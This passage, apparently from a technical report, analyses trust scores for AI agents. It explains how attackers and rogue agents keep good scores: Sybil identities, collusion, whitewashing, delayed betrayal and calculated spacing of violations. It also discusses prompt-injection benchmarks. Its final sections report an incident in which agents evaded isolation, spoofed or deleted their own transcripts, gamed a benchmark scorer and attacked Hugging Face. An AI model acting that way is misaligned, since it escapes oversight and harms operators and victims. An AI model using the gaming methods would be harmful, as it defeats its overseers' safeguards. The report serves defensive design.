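If the scoring system counts denied requests, a thief can lower an agent's score without filing a complaint. Suppose the forged invoice leads the invoice agent to request a payment to the thief's account. AgentCap traces where the account number came from, finds it only in untrusted content and refuses the payment. The refusal protects the money but lowers the agent's score by 30 percent. A few more such invoices, or a few retries after the first, could isolate the agent and stop all of the wholesaler's payments.

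The defence therefore lets an attacker who can't steal anything cause disruption. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrated a simpler version, in which attackers triggered false alarms in a model's safety filter to block legitimate users. A trust score can make the disruption last longer, because the agent may remain restricted after the malicious content is gone. AgentCap's benchmark results cover attacks and completed tasks, but not how many honest agents lost their privileges.

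#### Who should bear the penalty?

One reason to lower the agent's score is that it asked to pay a thief, so it is open to manipulation, and next time the request may get past the gate. But any other agent on the same model would probably have done the same. A lower score for this one would be a poor guide to how it compares with the others, and replacing it with an identical agent would solve nothing. If the operator thinks the weakness is dangerous, it should restrict payments for every agent that has it.

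Charging the source is fairer and often more useful, since blocking the thief's messages prevents the next attempt. AgentCap already records where sensitive values came from, so it has much of the information it needs, but its trust rule treats all denials alike. An operator could sort them by reason instead:

| Reason for the denial | Likely cause | Who should bear the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A required earlier step is missing | Poor planning or a badly written policy | Nobody, until someone has checked the policy |
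| The agent's score is too low | An earlier penalty | Nobody |
| The payee appears only in untrusted content | Planted instructions | The source of the content |
| The combination of permissions is forbidden | Probing, or a conflict between rules | The agent, unless the rules conflict |

A thief can also forge the source of an email. If the operator blocks whatever address appears on a malicious email, the thief can impersonate a real supplier and get that supplier blocked. The operator should therefore penalize the sender only after verifying its identity, and otherwise penalize only the message.

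Forgiving every denial that involves outside content would also let a bad agent avoid penalties by reading a suspicious file before each forbidden request. One compromise is to cap the penalty from each source. If all the invoices from one sender together count as at most one anomaly, the thief's three emails lower a new agent's score to 0.56 instead of 0.274. An agent that makes forbidden requests after reading material from many unrelated senders would still lose its privileges.

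None of this should delay containment. The software can refuse the payment and set the message aside immediately, then change the score once it has established the cause.

### Many agents demoted at once

The calculations so far treat each agent's false alarms as independent of the other agents'. On that assumption, a company with 100 agents, each producing 100 outcomes a day with a 1 percent false alarm rate, should expect AgentCap's default rule to isolate about one sound agent a day. Staff could probably cope with that. But if all 100 agents share a detector that goes wrong, they may all lose their privileges at the same time.

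Liu's results suggest how this might happen. Detectors ranked similarly by false alarms in both collections of tasks, so the false alarm rate depends heavily on the detector, and a poor one would affect every agent it monitors. A small change in how an operator uses a detector can also matter. Sheltron flagged 4.4 percent of the harmless outputs in the second collection, but 69.7 percent when Liu also gave it the user's request, an input that its encoder accepts but its documentation doesn't cover. At that rate, if every flag counted as an anomaly, AgentCap's rule would isolate most agents within about five outcomes.

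A model update can have the same effect even when the detector works correctly. If the new version looks up invoices in a different order, it may skip a step that the policy requires before a payment. Every agent on that model would then receive denials, even if the payments were correct.

Attackers can also target a safety model that agents share. *From Shield to Target* (2026) found that a single malicious document could overload such a model and leave other agents waiting for it. If the operator's software counts the resulting timeouts as failures by those agents, their scores could fall.

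Staged releases limit the damage. Microsoft's toolkit includes a shadow mode, which simulates actions without carrying them out, and a rollout plan that moves from no real traffic to 5 percent and then, after a person approves, to all of it. The tutorial's sample criteria are error rate and response time. An operator testing a detector should also count the known sound agents that would have lost privileges, ideally by running the new scoring rule on real records for some weeks before enforcing it.

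The operator can also watch for sudden jumps in the number of demotions. If 100 agents each have an independent 1 percent chance of a false demotion on a given day, five or more will be falsely demoted on the same day only about once in 300 days. Five demotions in a day are therefore good reason to look for a shared cause before penalising any more agents.

Pausing all demotions at that point would be risky, because a real attack on the shared model would produce the same jump. The operator could leave low-risk work running, hold payments and other irreversible actions for approval, and restore the previous version of the model or detector. The approvals would take staff time, but the wholesaler could keep matching invoices while someone found the fault.

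## How can a bad agent keep a good score?

A harmful agent can keep its privileges if the person controlling it, whether a dishonest owner or a thief, understands how the scorer calculates the score from events. Most of the methods for doing this are older than AI agents and were used against file-sharing networks and auction sites. By the early 2000s, researchers had proved which defences could work.

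### False identities that praise one another

If a score depends on other agents' reports, a thief can make a fraudulent supplier's agent look reliable by registering 200 more agents and having each one give it full marks. Douceur named this method in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and proved that a network of strangers can't rule it out without a central authority, except under unrealistic conditions.

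In Douceur's model, participants can sign their messages and can't break one another's cryptography, but nobody certifies who they are. A participant can test a newcomer itself or rely on others that have already accepted it. Two identities can only prove that they belong to two machines by doing something that one machine couldn't do alone, so a test has to use up some resource, such as computing time. Douceur proves four limits on such checks:

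- An attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as 50 participants.
- If the tests don't all happen at the same time, one machine can take them one after another and pass as any number of participants.
- If *q* accepted identities can vouch for a newcomer, *q* attackers working together can admit as many false identities as they like.
- If honest participants don't coordinate when they run their tests, even the weakest machine can pass as several. With 1,000 honest participants and ten vouchers required, it can pass as 100.

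To avoid all four, participants would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test every newcomer at the same time, and each newcomer would need more participants to vouch for it than there are bad participants in the whole system. An open network of agents can't meet these conditions, not least because anyone can rent more computing power.

The theorem doesn't apply to a closed company registry, because the department that issues identities is the authority the theorem assumes is missing. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that certification works only if the authority gives each entity exactly one identity and revokes lost or stolen identities. According to the survey, the first condition takes a manual or in-person check in practice. Many companies will let software create agents automatically, and one department may have good reason to run fifty. The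 registry should therefore record who owns each agent, and the scorer should treat praise from agents with the same owner as coming from one source.

Internet domains are a weaker substitute because one person can register a hundred of them. Hood's draft accepts control of a domain as one basis for its strongest identity tier, but checking who controls each domain doesn't show that different domains belong to different people.

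#### Which scoring rules can resist them?

A designer who can't keep false identities out might look for a formula that makes them useless. A reputation function turns a network of ratings into scores. It is sybilproof if nobody can gain by adding identities, and symmetric if it uses only the pattern of ratings and ignores who the agents are. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), Cheng and Friedman showed in 2005 that no symmetric reputation function is sybilproof, but some asymmetric ones are. The theorem excludes trivial rules, such as giving every agent the same score.

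A bad agent can build a complete copy of the network out of false identities, with one of them in the position of the best-rated agent. A symmetric function gives that false identity the same score as the real best-rated agent, because their positions are identical. An asymmetric function can start from agents that the scorer already has reason to trust, so a copy with no links to them gains nothing.

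*Anduin* (2026), a proposed reputation system for agent marketplaces, starts from the buyer's own payments. Suppose a buyer's agent has paid a haulage agent €2,000 and a customs agent €500, and is considering a warehouse agent. Trust flows from the buyer to the two agents it has paid, then to their other customers, and then to the warehouse agent if those customers have paid it. The trust passing between any two agents cannot exceed the amount paid between them. The warehouse agent's score is the largest total that can reach it, so it cannot exceed the €2,500 the buyer has paid.

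A thief could create a thousand false customers that claim to have spent millions at the warehouse. If they have spent only €300 in total with the haulage agent and nothing with the customs agent, they can add at most €300 to the score. The thief would have had to buy €300 of real haulage, unless the haulage agent was also dishonest. But a good newcomer with no shared customers scores zero, and *Anduin* can't rank candidates that all reach the cap.

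According to *MeritRank* (2022), several scores that start from a trusted agent, and that earlier researchers considered Sybil tolerant, are still open to attack because every false identity along a path can receive a positive score. Whether a score is Sybil-proof also depends on what counts as a successful attack. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* finds that a 2011 impossibility result by Seuken and Parkes does not hold under stricter definitions of the attacker's benefit. An operator should therefore ask a vendor that advertises a "Sybil-proof" score which definition it uses.

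Cheng and Friedman's result matters less in a closed registry, where an attacker can't add agents freely. An ordinary average of reports is then safe from invented reviewers, but real reviewers can still distort it by lying.

### Real agents that trade praise

Two suppliers might agree to have their agents confirm each other's deliveries, including those that never arrived. Identity checks don't catch this, because both agents are real and belong to different firms. Two teams within a company could do the same if both want their agents to reach a higher tier in the company's registry.

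Requiring proof of payment makes it more expensive for colluding agents to praise each other, but they can pay each other and send the money back. If a marketplace charges a 2 percent fee, €10,000 of sham business costs them €200. A scorer can limit the benefit by capping how much any one partner adds to an agent's score, so that the hundredth favourable report from the same supplier adds nothing.

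It is better not to let the agent choose who checks its work. Chishti and colleagues recommend assigning verifiers at random and, for high-stakes tasks, having others repeat the check independently. If a fifth of the verifiers would lie for the agent and the scorer draws three at random, at least two are liars in about 10 percent of draws, and all three are in 0.8 percent. An agent that picks its own verifiers can get three liars every time. Random assignment needs a large pool, though, and a firm with only four people qualified to check payments doesn't have one.

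### A new name after a bad record

*Whitewashing* means abandoning an identity with a bad record and registering a new one. Under AgentCap's default rule, a new agent needs 79 normal outcomes to make up for a single anomaly. An owner who can register the agent again under another name avoids that wait.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed this as a repeated game. In each round, the players meet in random pairs, and each cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, they earn 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Some players leave after every round, and newcomers replace them.

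When players can't change their names, they can keep everyone cooperating by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. When new names are free and players trust newcomers, a player can cheat, earn 2, change names and do it again. The players can prevent this by treating every newcomer badly at first, which Friedman and Resnick call paying dues. A player who changes names then loses about as much as they gained by cheating.

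Distrusting newcomers is unfair to the honest ones, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation. The proof assumes a large population, players who eventually leave, free name changes, and a small but lasting rate of malicious players or honest mistakes. Without mistakes or malice, players could trust newcomers and agree that everyone would stop cooperating forever if anyone cheated once. Under that agreement, a single typing error would end all cooperation.

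A new identity should never be worth more than a damaged one. AgentCap's starting score of 0.8 breaks this rule wherever owners can register agents freely. Microsoft's calibration guide starts an agent at 600 if a verified person sponsors it, so the owner of an agent that has dropped to 450 would gain 150 points by registering it again. To prevent that, the registry could count the sponsor's earlier agents against a new one.

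Friedman and Resnick consider two other remedies. One is an entry fee, which makes new names expensive but also keeps out honest participants who have little to gain. The other is a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A certificate issuer gives each person only one per community, without revealing who the person is. That would suit a marketplace where suppliers want to keep their customers secret from competitors.

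A company registry also avoids this result if it ties every agent to an owner and keeps old entries, but it can still whitewash agents by accident. AgentMesh's specification derives an agent's identifier from its public key, so an agent that staff restore with a new key could return with the default score of 500 unless the registry links the two identifiers. If an agent's model changes but its identifier stays the same, the problem is instead how much of the old score should carry over.

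### Small jobs, then a large theft

An agent can earn a good score on low-value tasks, then use it to commit one large fraud. In Microsoft's trust server, 20 successes in a row raise a new agent's score from 500 to 700, whatever the tasks are worth. Twenty honest jobs at €10 each could therefore qualify an agent to handle a €4,800 payment. Those jobs needn't cost the thief anything, since customers pay for the work.

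An agent may earn a good record honestly, with no plan to defraud anyone, before a thief takes it over or buys it from its owner. Human sellers can do the same, but the honest phase takes less work with software, because an agent can complete hundreds of small jobs while the thief does something else.

Separate records for each kind of task help only if they also separate tasks by value. A long record of paying €20 bills is evidence that an agent can handle €20 bills, but the temptation and the possible loss are much larger at €20,000. An operator worried about delayed betrayal should cap transaction values at every trust level, not just the low ones.

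A cap limits the loss but doesn't make the fraud unprofitable. For that, the thief has to have something to lose. Chishti and colleagues suggest that agents post collateral, which they forfeit for poor performance. We can estimate how much is enough. If fraud brings in *L*, the chance of discovery is *d*, and discovery costs the owner a deposit *C* and future profits *F*, then fraud doesn't pay when

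*d* × (*C* + *F*) > *L*

If the chance of discovery is 80 percent, it takes a deposit of more than €6,000 to deter a thief with no future business from stealing a €4,800 payment. For a supplier that expects another €5,000 in profit, a little over €1,000 is enough. Large deposits therefore burden honest newcomers most, as entry fees do. When the deposit would have to exceed the payment, having a person approve the payment is usually simpler.

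### How much misconduct does the formula forgive?

A bad agent can also alternate between good and bad behaviour. If a score can recover, the agent can make up for some violations by behaving well, and with a published formula we can calculate how many. Under AgentCap's default rule, for example, a normal outcome closes 1 percent of the gap between the score and 1, and an anomaly removes 30 percent of the score. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent loses important privileges when its score falls below 0.5.

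1. To stay at 0.5 or above after an anomaly, the agent must have at least 0.5/0.7 = 0.714 beforehand.
2. Starting from 0.5, the gap to 1 is 0.5. After *n* normal outcomes it is 0.5 × 0.99^*n*.
3. The gap has to shrink to 0.286, which takes 56 normal outcomes and brings the score to 0.715.
4. One anomaly then lowers the score to 0.501, and the cycle can start again.

The agent can therefore have one recorded anomaly in every 57 outcomes indefinitely without crossing the threshold. At a hundred outcomes a day, that is about 640 recorded anomalies a year. If the software detects only a quarter of the violations and counts the rest as normal, the agent can commit four violations in every 57 outcomes. *AgentCap* isolates an agent when its score falls below 0.3, which an agent can avoid with one recorded anomaly in every 22 outcomes.

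The spacing of anomalies matters as much as their rate. A bad agent with an anomaly at exactly every 22nd outcome, or 4.5 percent of the time, is never isolated. A sound agent with false alarms on a random 5 percent of its outcomes is isolated after about 110 outcomes on average, because several false alarms eventually fall close together.

Raising the threshold doesn't fully solve this. An anomaly puts any agent below a threshold higher than 0.7, but the agent can raise its score again. In the sample banking policy, which requires 0.8 to send money, an agent could make one bad payment, lose the privilege for 79 normal outcomes and then make another. The published formula also gives every normal outcome the same credit, so an agent could regain the right to send money through harmless reads alone.

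Keeping the formula secret offers some protection, but the agent learns roughly what its score is whenever the software refuses a request. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) notes that many reputation systems rely on ad hoc protections, such as keeping algorithms secret and avoiding high-stakes uses. It proposes a system with a provable guarantee instead.

An operator can close most of the gap with rules that don't depend on the current score:

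- **Long-run counts.** If a sound agent sets off false alarms on 0.4 percent of its outcomes, it will have about four in 1,000. It will have 12 or more less than once in a thousand such periods, provided the alarms are independent. An agent that violates the rules once in 57 outcomes will have 17 or 18, so a limit of 12 would catch it. A lifetime count with no allowance for volume would eventually catch every sound agent too, unless it included only confirmed violations.
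- **Severity rules.** A confirmed attempt to send money to a thief leads to demotion however good the score is. This leaves only minor violations for an agent to space out.
- **Value limits.** The operator caps the total an agent can pay without approval in a week. With a cap of €500, an agent that games the score perfectly can still steal no more than €500 a week.
- **Recovery by kind of work.** Only supervised or low-value payments help restore the right to make payments, and reading a balance doesn't.

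### ERC-8004, where anyone can leave a rating

ERC-8004 is the clearest case of an open registry under these pressures because its records are public. Its contracts went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and on two related blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. By 13 May, people and platforms had registered more than 170,000 agents.

To rate an agent, a client sends the registry a number, the number of decimal places and up to two labels, such as "uptime". The client may add a link to a file containing proof of payment, but the registry neither requires nor checks this proof. The registry rejects ratings from the agent's registered owner and from operators the owner has authorised, but the owner can get around this by rating the agent from a new wallet.

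Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of filing one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Ratings with no stated payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
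| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A simple average of these ratings is easy to move. Even if a scorer limits every rating to 0–100, an agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs only ten more at 100 to reach 90, which would cost about 3 cents on Base. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent needed only one top rating to reach 90. Without a limit, one extreme rating can move any average to any value, so a single hostile rater could also ruin the best-rated agent's score.

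A transaction may have taken place even when evidence of it is missing, so Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments. Only 6.2 percent of reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there typically use, and those reviewers wrote 5.1 percent of the ratings. Some reviewers may have paid in other ways, but it's hard to believe that most of these ratings come from customers.

The figures for coordination are less certain. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets received their first money from the same source, directly or through a chain of other wallets. This is a reasonable sign of common control, but independent reviewers would also look connected if a platform paid their first transaction fees. The rating patterns are some further evidence of coordination. Groups of linked reviewers gave the same scores and labels to many agents, and one reviewer on Base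 rated the same agent 1,181 times.

Coordinated ratings don't always inflate scores. Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the flagged ratings had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Much of the activity looks like automated filling of an empty registry. There was also little to steal, since the median agent on Base had received 70 cents in payments. The study shows that faking a score costs far less than even that, but it doesn't establish that anyone lost money through a manipulated score.

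#### Would the proposed repairs work?

The ERC-8004 specification warns about Sybil attacks and requires anyone who requests a summary to list the reviewers to include. Its designers never presented the raw average as a trust score. A payments agent that lists every reviewer and takes the average is using a symmetric rule, which Cheng and Friedman's theorem rules out. The theorem permits asymmetric rules, such as listing only reviewers the payments agent already trusts, but those reviewers will have rated very few of the agents.

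Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median. An attacker then needs roughly as many false ratings as there are honest ones, but rated agents have only two to seven ratings on average, so the attack still costs pennies. The median helps only when combined with another of their proposals, a cap on the influence of each group of wallets funded from the same source. They also suggest that reviewers put down a stake that they lose after a successful dispute. This would make lying more expensive, but someone would have to judge the dispute.

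*AgentValve* (2026), a proposed system for authorising payments between agents, uses links of trust to limit false identities. A thief can create any number of agents and have them trust one another without limit, but this doesn't increase how much honest agents trust the group.

The standard also provides for a third registry, where independent validators would record checks of an agent's work. These checks could supply better evidence than ratings, but *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) describes the registry as not yet meaningfully populated, and Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment by mid-May.

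An ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token. The registry files ratings under the agent's number, so when an owner sells an agent with a good record, the buyer gets the ratings too. A scorer could reset the agent to a newcomer's score after every sale.

### Harm that never reaches the score

None of these defences helps if nothing records the harm. Some attacks on agents protected by AgentCap succeeded because the attacker changed a detail that the policy didn't check, or inserted the change through a field that the policy had left unlabelled. Unless someone later marks the resulting call as an anomaly, it raises the agent's score.

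Late discovery causes a similar problem. If the wholesaler learns in June that its agent paid a forged invoice in March, the agent may have logged 9,000 more outcomes since then. Entering the anomaly in June lowers the agent's current score but leaves its scores for the months in between uncorrected. A scorer that keeps the full log can correct the March entry, recalculate the later scores, and check which other payments the agent made while its score was too high.

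A language model judging the agent's work catches some of this, but it reads text that the agent produced. A false account of a payment or an instruction hidden in an invoice that the agent quotes can mislead it. An agent may also behave well only when it recognises a test. Chishti and colleagues warn that agents can learn to pass familiar tests without real competence, and cite an experiment in which language models learned to manipulate their evaluators.

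Random audits of real work are harder to game, provided the agent can't tell in advance which tasks staff will check and the staff use independent evidence, such as a call to the supplier. But they are slow. If one in 57 of the invoice agent's outcomes is a violation that the software misses, staff who check one of its hundred daily outcomes will take 57 days on average to find one. Checking five a day reduces that to about 11 days.

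## What evidence is there that these scores prevent harm?

The best evidence comes from an experiment with teams of coding agents. When the researchers added a trust score to the teams' other defences, the share of attacks blocked rose from about 80 to 92 percent, and false alarms became rarer. The other results come from a system that combines its score with several stronger controls, a simulation without a language model, and a study in which the experimenters set the level of trust themselves. None of the four papers reports data from a deployment, so they don't show how often a score has prevented a real loss.

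### Results with and without the score

Researchers can only tell what a score contributes by running the same agents against the same attacks with and without it. AgentCap's benchmark results are the most impressive of the four, but they don't include this comparison.

*AgentCap* tests two OpenAI models on two public benchmarks that hide instructions in material an agent reads while it works. AgentDojo has 949 attacked tasks in banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases. Each model ran both benchmarks, first unprotected and then behind AgentCap's authorization gate.

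| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, before and after | Tasks completed under attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63%, 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23%, 0% | 75.68%, 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24%, 8.63% | 74.10%, 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95%, 0% | 72.96%, 65.37% |

When nobody was attacking, agents also completed fewer of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks with the gate than without it, about three fewer with GPT-4o and seven fewer with GPT-5.4. Each result comes from a single run, so differences that small could be chance. With GPT-4o, agents completed 78 percent of the ordinary tasks under AgentCap and 68 percent under Progent, a competing defence.

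The drop in successful attacks is too large to be due to chance, but the test conditions favoured the defence. Both benchmarks date from 2024, so nobody wrote their attacks to get past AgentCap. The researchers also wrote each policy from descriptions of the tasks users would request, then froze it. The wholesaler would have to write its policy before knowing what people will ask for.

It's unclear how much of the drop is due to the trust score, which is only one of seven conditions that a call must meet. The preprint tests several of the other controls in separate scenarios, including the check on where a payee's details came from and the ban on certain combinations of permissions. But no test removes the score, and the sweep of 23 settings only changed how it behaved.

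The trust score probably did little to prevent harm. Under the sample banking policy, a new agent already has a high enough score to send money. If each benchmark task began with a fresh score, the first malicious call would have passed the score check, and another control must have stopped it. The score could have blocked a second attempt, but it could also have blocked a payment the user wanted, so it may explain some of the lost tasks. The researchers could measure the score's effect by repeating the runs with every agent's score fixed at 1.

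#### The one direct comparison

*DynaTrust* compares versions of its system with and without a trust score. The system protects a team of agents that send one another instructions. A small screening model lets plainly harmless instructions through and refers the rest to a jury of other agents, which votes on whether to block them. The outcome raises or lowers the sender's trust score. Votes from jurors with higher scores count for more, and the system replaces any agent whose score falls below 0.3 with a clean copy.

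In the experiment, the agents solved standard programming problems together. Some behaved normally until a trigger appeared, then inserted malicious instructions or code. There were five ordinary tasks for every attack. The researchers repeated the experiment with four frameworks for running agents and five language models, 20 combinations in all. The table averages the published results across all 20 and leaves out attacks that the underlying model refused without help.

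| Version | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Screening model only | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| Jury only | 40.5% | 14.9% |
| Everything except the trust score | 80.2% | 6.6% |
| Full system | 92.3% | 2.4% |

Adding the score improved both figures in all 20 combinations, raising the share of attacks blocked by 5 to 21 percentage points. This is fairly good evidence that the score helped in this setting, though every combination drew on the same collections of tasks and attacks.

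It's harder to tell how the score helped, because it affects both the jury's votes and the decision to isolate an agent, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. In the table, the share of attacks blocked also doubles when the screening model is added to the jury. The screening model shouldn't cause that increase, since the paper describes it as only deciding which instructions the jury doesn't need to see. The version without a score probably has some other feature that the jury-only version lacks, and that feature may matter more than the score.

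The researchers also tested a much simpler rule that isolated an agent after any failed check, regardless of its record. This rule blocked 94.8 percent of attacks, slightly more than DynaTrust, but it wrongly flagged 15.3 percent of ordinary tasks. Agents completed only 66.5 percent of their ordinary tasks under the rule, compared with 84.9 percent under DynaTrust and 85.4 percent with no defence. If an operator already isolates agents after one failed check, switching to a score like DynaTrust's would therefore let its agents complete more ordinary tasks, but a few more attacks would succeed.

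The results may not hold in a workplace where attacks are rare. One task in six was an attack, so there was plenty of bad behaviour to base the score on, and at the rates in the table nearly 90 percent of alarms would be real. If one task in 10,000 were an attack, fewer than one alarm in 250 would be real, and a score based on those alarms would mostly penalise sound agents. The researchers plan to test DynaTrust in real applications but haven't yet done so.

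### How fast does a score catch an agent that turns bad?

*DynaTrust* follows one bad agent through a 100-turn session with 20 attacks. The agent's score fell sharply after attacks at turns 7 and 34, and partly recovered each time while the agent behaved well. The score did not drop below 0.3 until turn 69, when it reached 0.226 and the system replaced the agent. Until then, the team depended on the screening model and the jury to catch each malicious instruction. A rule that isolated the agent after one failed check could have removed it at turn 7.

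Trust-Gated Capability Control (TGCC) responded much faster in a simulation by Nipu and colleagues. The simulated agent passes about 90 percent of the checks in every layer for 80 steps. Its claims then become unreliable, and it passes only 30 percent of the checks on accuracy, but it remains as agreeable as before and passes 93 percent of the checks on behaviour. Over 400 runs, TGCC withdrew the agent's high-risk capability after an average of 3.1 steps (median 2). A gate that considered only behaviour would never have withdrawn it.

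The simulation drew each check's result at random, using the reliability the researchers had assigned to the agent at that point, and didn't involve a language model. So when the agent became unreliable, the accuracy check began to fail 70 percent of the time. Like the proofs, the simulation assumes that every layer has an informative check, so it doesn't show what happens when the check can't recognise a forged invoice.

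Another reason TGCC stops the bad agent quickly may be that its threshold is too strict for sound agents. A sound agent's combined score can settle at about 0.58, just above the 0.55 at which TGCC withdraws the capability. Two failed accuracy checks in a row would lower the score to about 0.54. A sound agent that fails one check in ten will fail two in a row roughly once every hundred checks. Nipu and colleagues don't report how often TGCC would stop a sound agent.

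In the other numerical results, the combined score stayed within its proven limits in all 20,000 random trials, and the simulated scores differed from the predicted resting values by 0.007 on average. This is good evidence that the formulas work as proved, but it doesn't show how often real agents start misbehaving or whether anyone would notice.

### Does higher trust create new risks?

A high score can cause harm if it makes other agents less careful. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) studied this by pairing an agent that holds confidential information with one that asks for help. In one scene, a gold company's warehouse catches fire, and an employee asks the manager for the door code. The manager's instructions say that it trusts the employee either very much or not at all.

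The researchers recorded 1,488 conversations across 19 scenes set in companies, on deep-sea expeditions and in a Mars colony. They set trust at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and measured how often the final answer revealed more than the task required. The rates for agents running on the AgentScope framework were as follows.

| Model | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
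| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Exposure also depended on the framework. With DeepSeek, it rose with trust from 38 to 56 percent on AutoGen and from 26 to 47 percent on LangGraph. In a few scenes, though, exposure fell as trust rose.

Xu and colleagues call this the Trust-Vulnerability Paradox because they report that higher trust also helps agents complete their tasks. Their evidence for that benefit is weak. The success rates they quote for Llama-3-8B, 5 percent at low trust and 71 percent at high trust, are the same as its exposure rates, so they may have counted one thing twice. They give no other figures that show the gain in success separately.

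The increase in exposure is better supported, but the experiment's design may cause some of it. As trust rises, the experiment loosens the keeper's rules for refusing and lets it answer in more detail. Some disclosures may be sensible, such as giving a trusted employee the door code during a fire. The researchers turned off tools and memory and assigned the trust levels themselves, so the study doesn't test a score that an agent has earned.

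If the wholesaler puts "this agent has a score of 950" in the payments agent's instructions, the payments agent may become more willing to reveal suppliers' bank details. A gateway can instead use the score to decide which calls to allow, without showing the score to the model. Low trust doesn't reliably prevent disclosure either, since the keeper still revealed too much in 5 to 13 percent of conversations on AgentScope.

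Xu and colleagues also reduced exposure without lowering trust. One method split each secret among several keepers, so that none could reveal all of it alone. Another had a guardian agent check replies before they went out. At high trust, splitting the secrets cut Llama-3-8B's exposure from 71 to 38 percent, and the guardian cut it to 36 percent. At low trust, however, splitting raised exposure from 5 to 15 percent, which the researchers attribute to the extra messages between keepers. Either method protects particular secrets more directly than a score does.

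### The first bad act

A trust score summarises what an agent has already done, but the worst damage may come from the first bad thing it does. Suppose the invoice agent handles 10,000 invoices correctly and then sends €50,000 to a thief. No formula could lower its score before that payment, because until then the record contains nothing to count against it. This limitation matters much less when harm builds up in small amounts. If an agent overpays every supplier by €20, demoting it after the third payment prevents most of the loss.

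The usual argument is that new agents should have too few privileges to do much damage. If the wholesaler caps a new agent's payments at €100, the first bad payment costs at most €100, and the agent loses privileges before it qualifies to make larger payments. This works well against faults that appear early, such as a configuration error that makes the agent pay every bill twice.

Capping an agent only at the start works badly when the first bad act can come at any time. Suppose the invoice agent does 100 tasks a day for two years, and the wholesaler lifts the cap after one month. If one planted instruction arrives during those two years, and is equally likely to come with any task, there is a 96 percent chance that it comes after the cap is lifted. A thief who builds up a good score on purpose will wait until the cap is lifted.

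If every agent has a permanent payment cap, the cap limits the first loss, and the score affects only how many more bad payments follow. Caps for experienced agents have to be high enough for them to do their work, so some risk of loss remains.

Of the tested systems, only *DynaTrust* and *AgentCap* have published starting scores. *DynaTrust* starts every agent at full trust, and *AgentCap*'s sample policy lets a new agent send money on its first day. Their results therefore don't show whether limiting unproven agents' privileges reduces losses. To test that, researchers could assign two groups of new agents the same work, expose them to the same attacks, limit only one group's privileges, and compare the losses and the work completed.

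### Coordination outside approved channels

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is a harder test of both arguments. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had tried to keep them isolated. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. These findings come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For this investigation, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

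TechCentral.ie doesn't mention a trust score on either side, so the incident isn't an example of one failing. But a scorer that reads only approved channels would have missed the messages on the board. An agent could have planned the attack there, done its assigned work normally and kept a good score until the attack began.

Because each agent's score is calculated separately, agents can also coordinate to spread suspicious behaviour so thinly that no single score falls far. If one agent attempts 700 forbidden requests and the software refuses each one, AgentCap's default rule isolates the agent after the third. If 700 new agents each make one forbidden request and are refused, every score drops from 0.8 to 0.56, and none of the agents is isolated or loses write access, even though the software has recorded 700 warnings.

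Operators should also keep the logs used for scoring on a system that the agents can't write to. The agents in this incident found ways to "spoof, edit or delete" their own transcripts, and they ran several projects to trick the automated scorer of a security benchmark. That scorer marked test results rather than trust, but agents willing to do this might also try to manipulate a trust score.

Shared credentials can also give an agent a good record it didn't earn. One agent found Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet and passed them to the group, and an agent later used them in the break-in. A scoring system that identified visitors by their credentials could have credited the attackers with the real owner's record, and then its limits on newcomers wouldn't have applied to them.

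The incident is also evidence against the claim that limiting unproven agents contains the damage they can do. OpenAI hadn't enabled internet access or communication between the agents, which is a tighter limit than most new agents would face. The agents got around it by exploiting the company's research infrastructure. A limit or a demotion helps only if the agent can't get around the software that enforces it.

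OpenAI's planned changes deal mainly with containment and monitoring. The company will restrict internet access, isolate test environments more strictly, invest more in monitoring the models' written reasoning, and pause some activity when staff can't quickly explain a security alert. An operator that uses trust scores could also check the whole group by counting refused requests across all its agents and comparing network traffic with the log of approved messages. If traffic between agents matched no approved message, the operator would have a reason to stop those agents, even if they all had excellent scores.

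## How does a demoted agent get its privileges back?

A demoted agent can regain its privileges when a timer runs out, when its score recovers, when a repaired version passes a test, or when a person restores them. These routes give very different evidence about whether the fault behind the demotion is gone.

### Release after a fixed time

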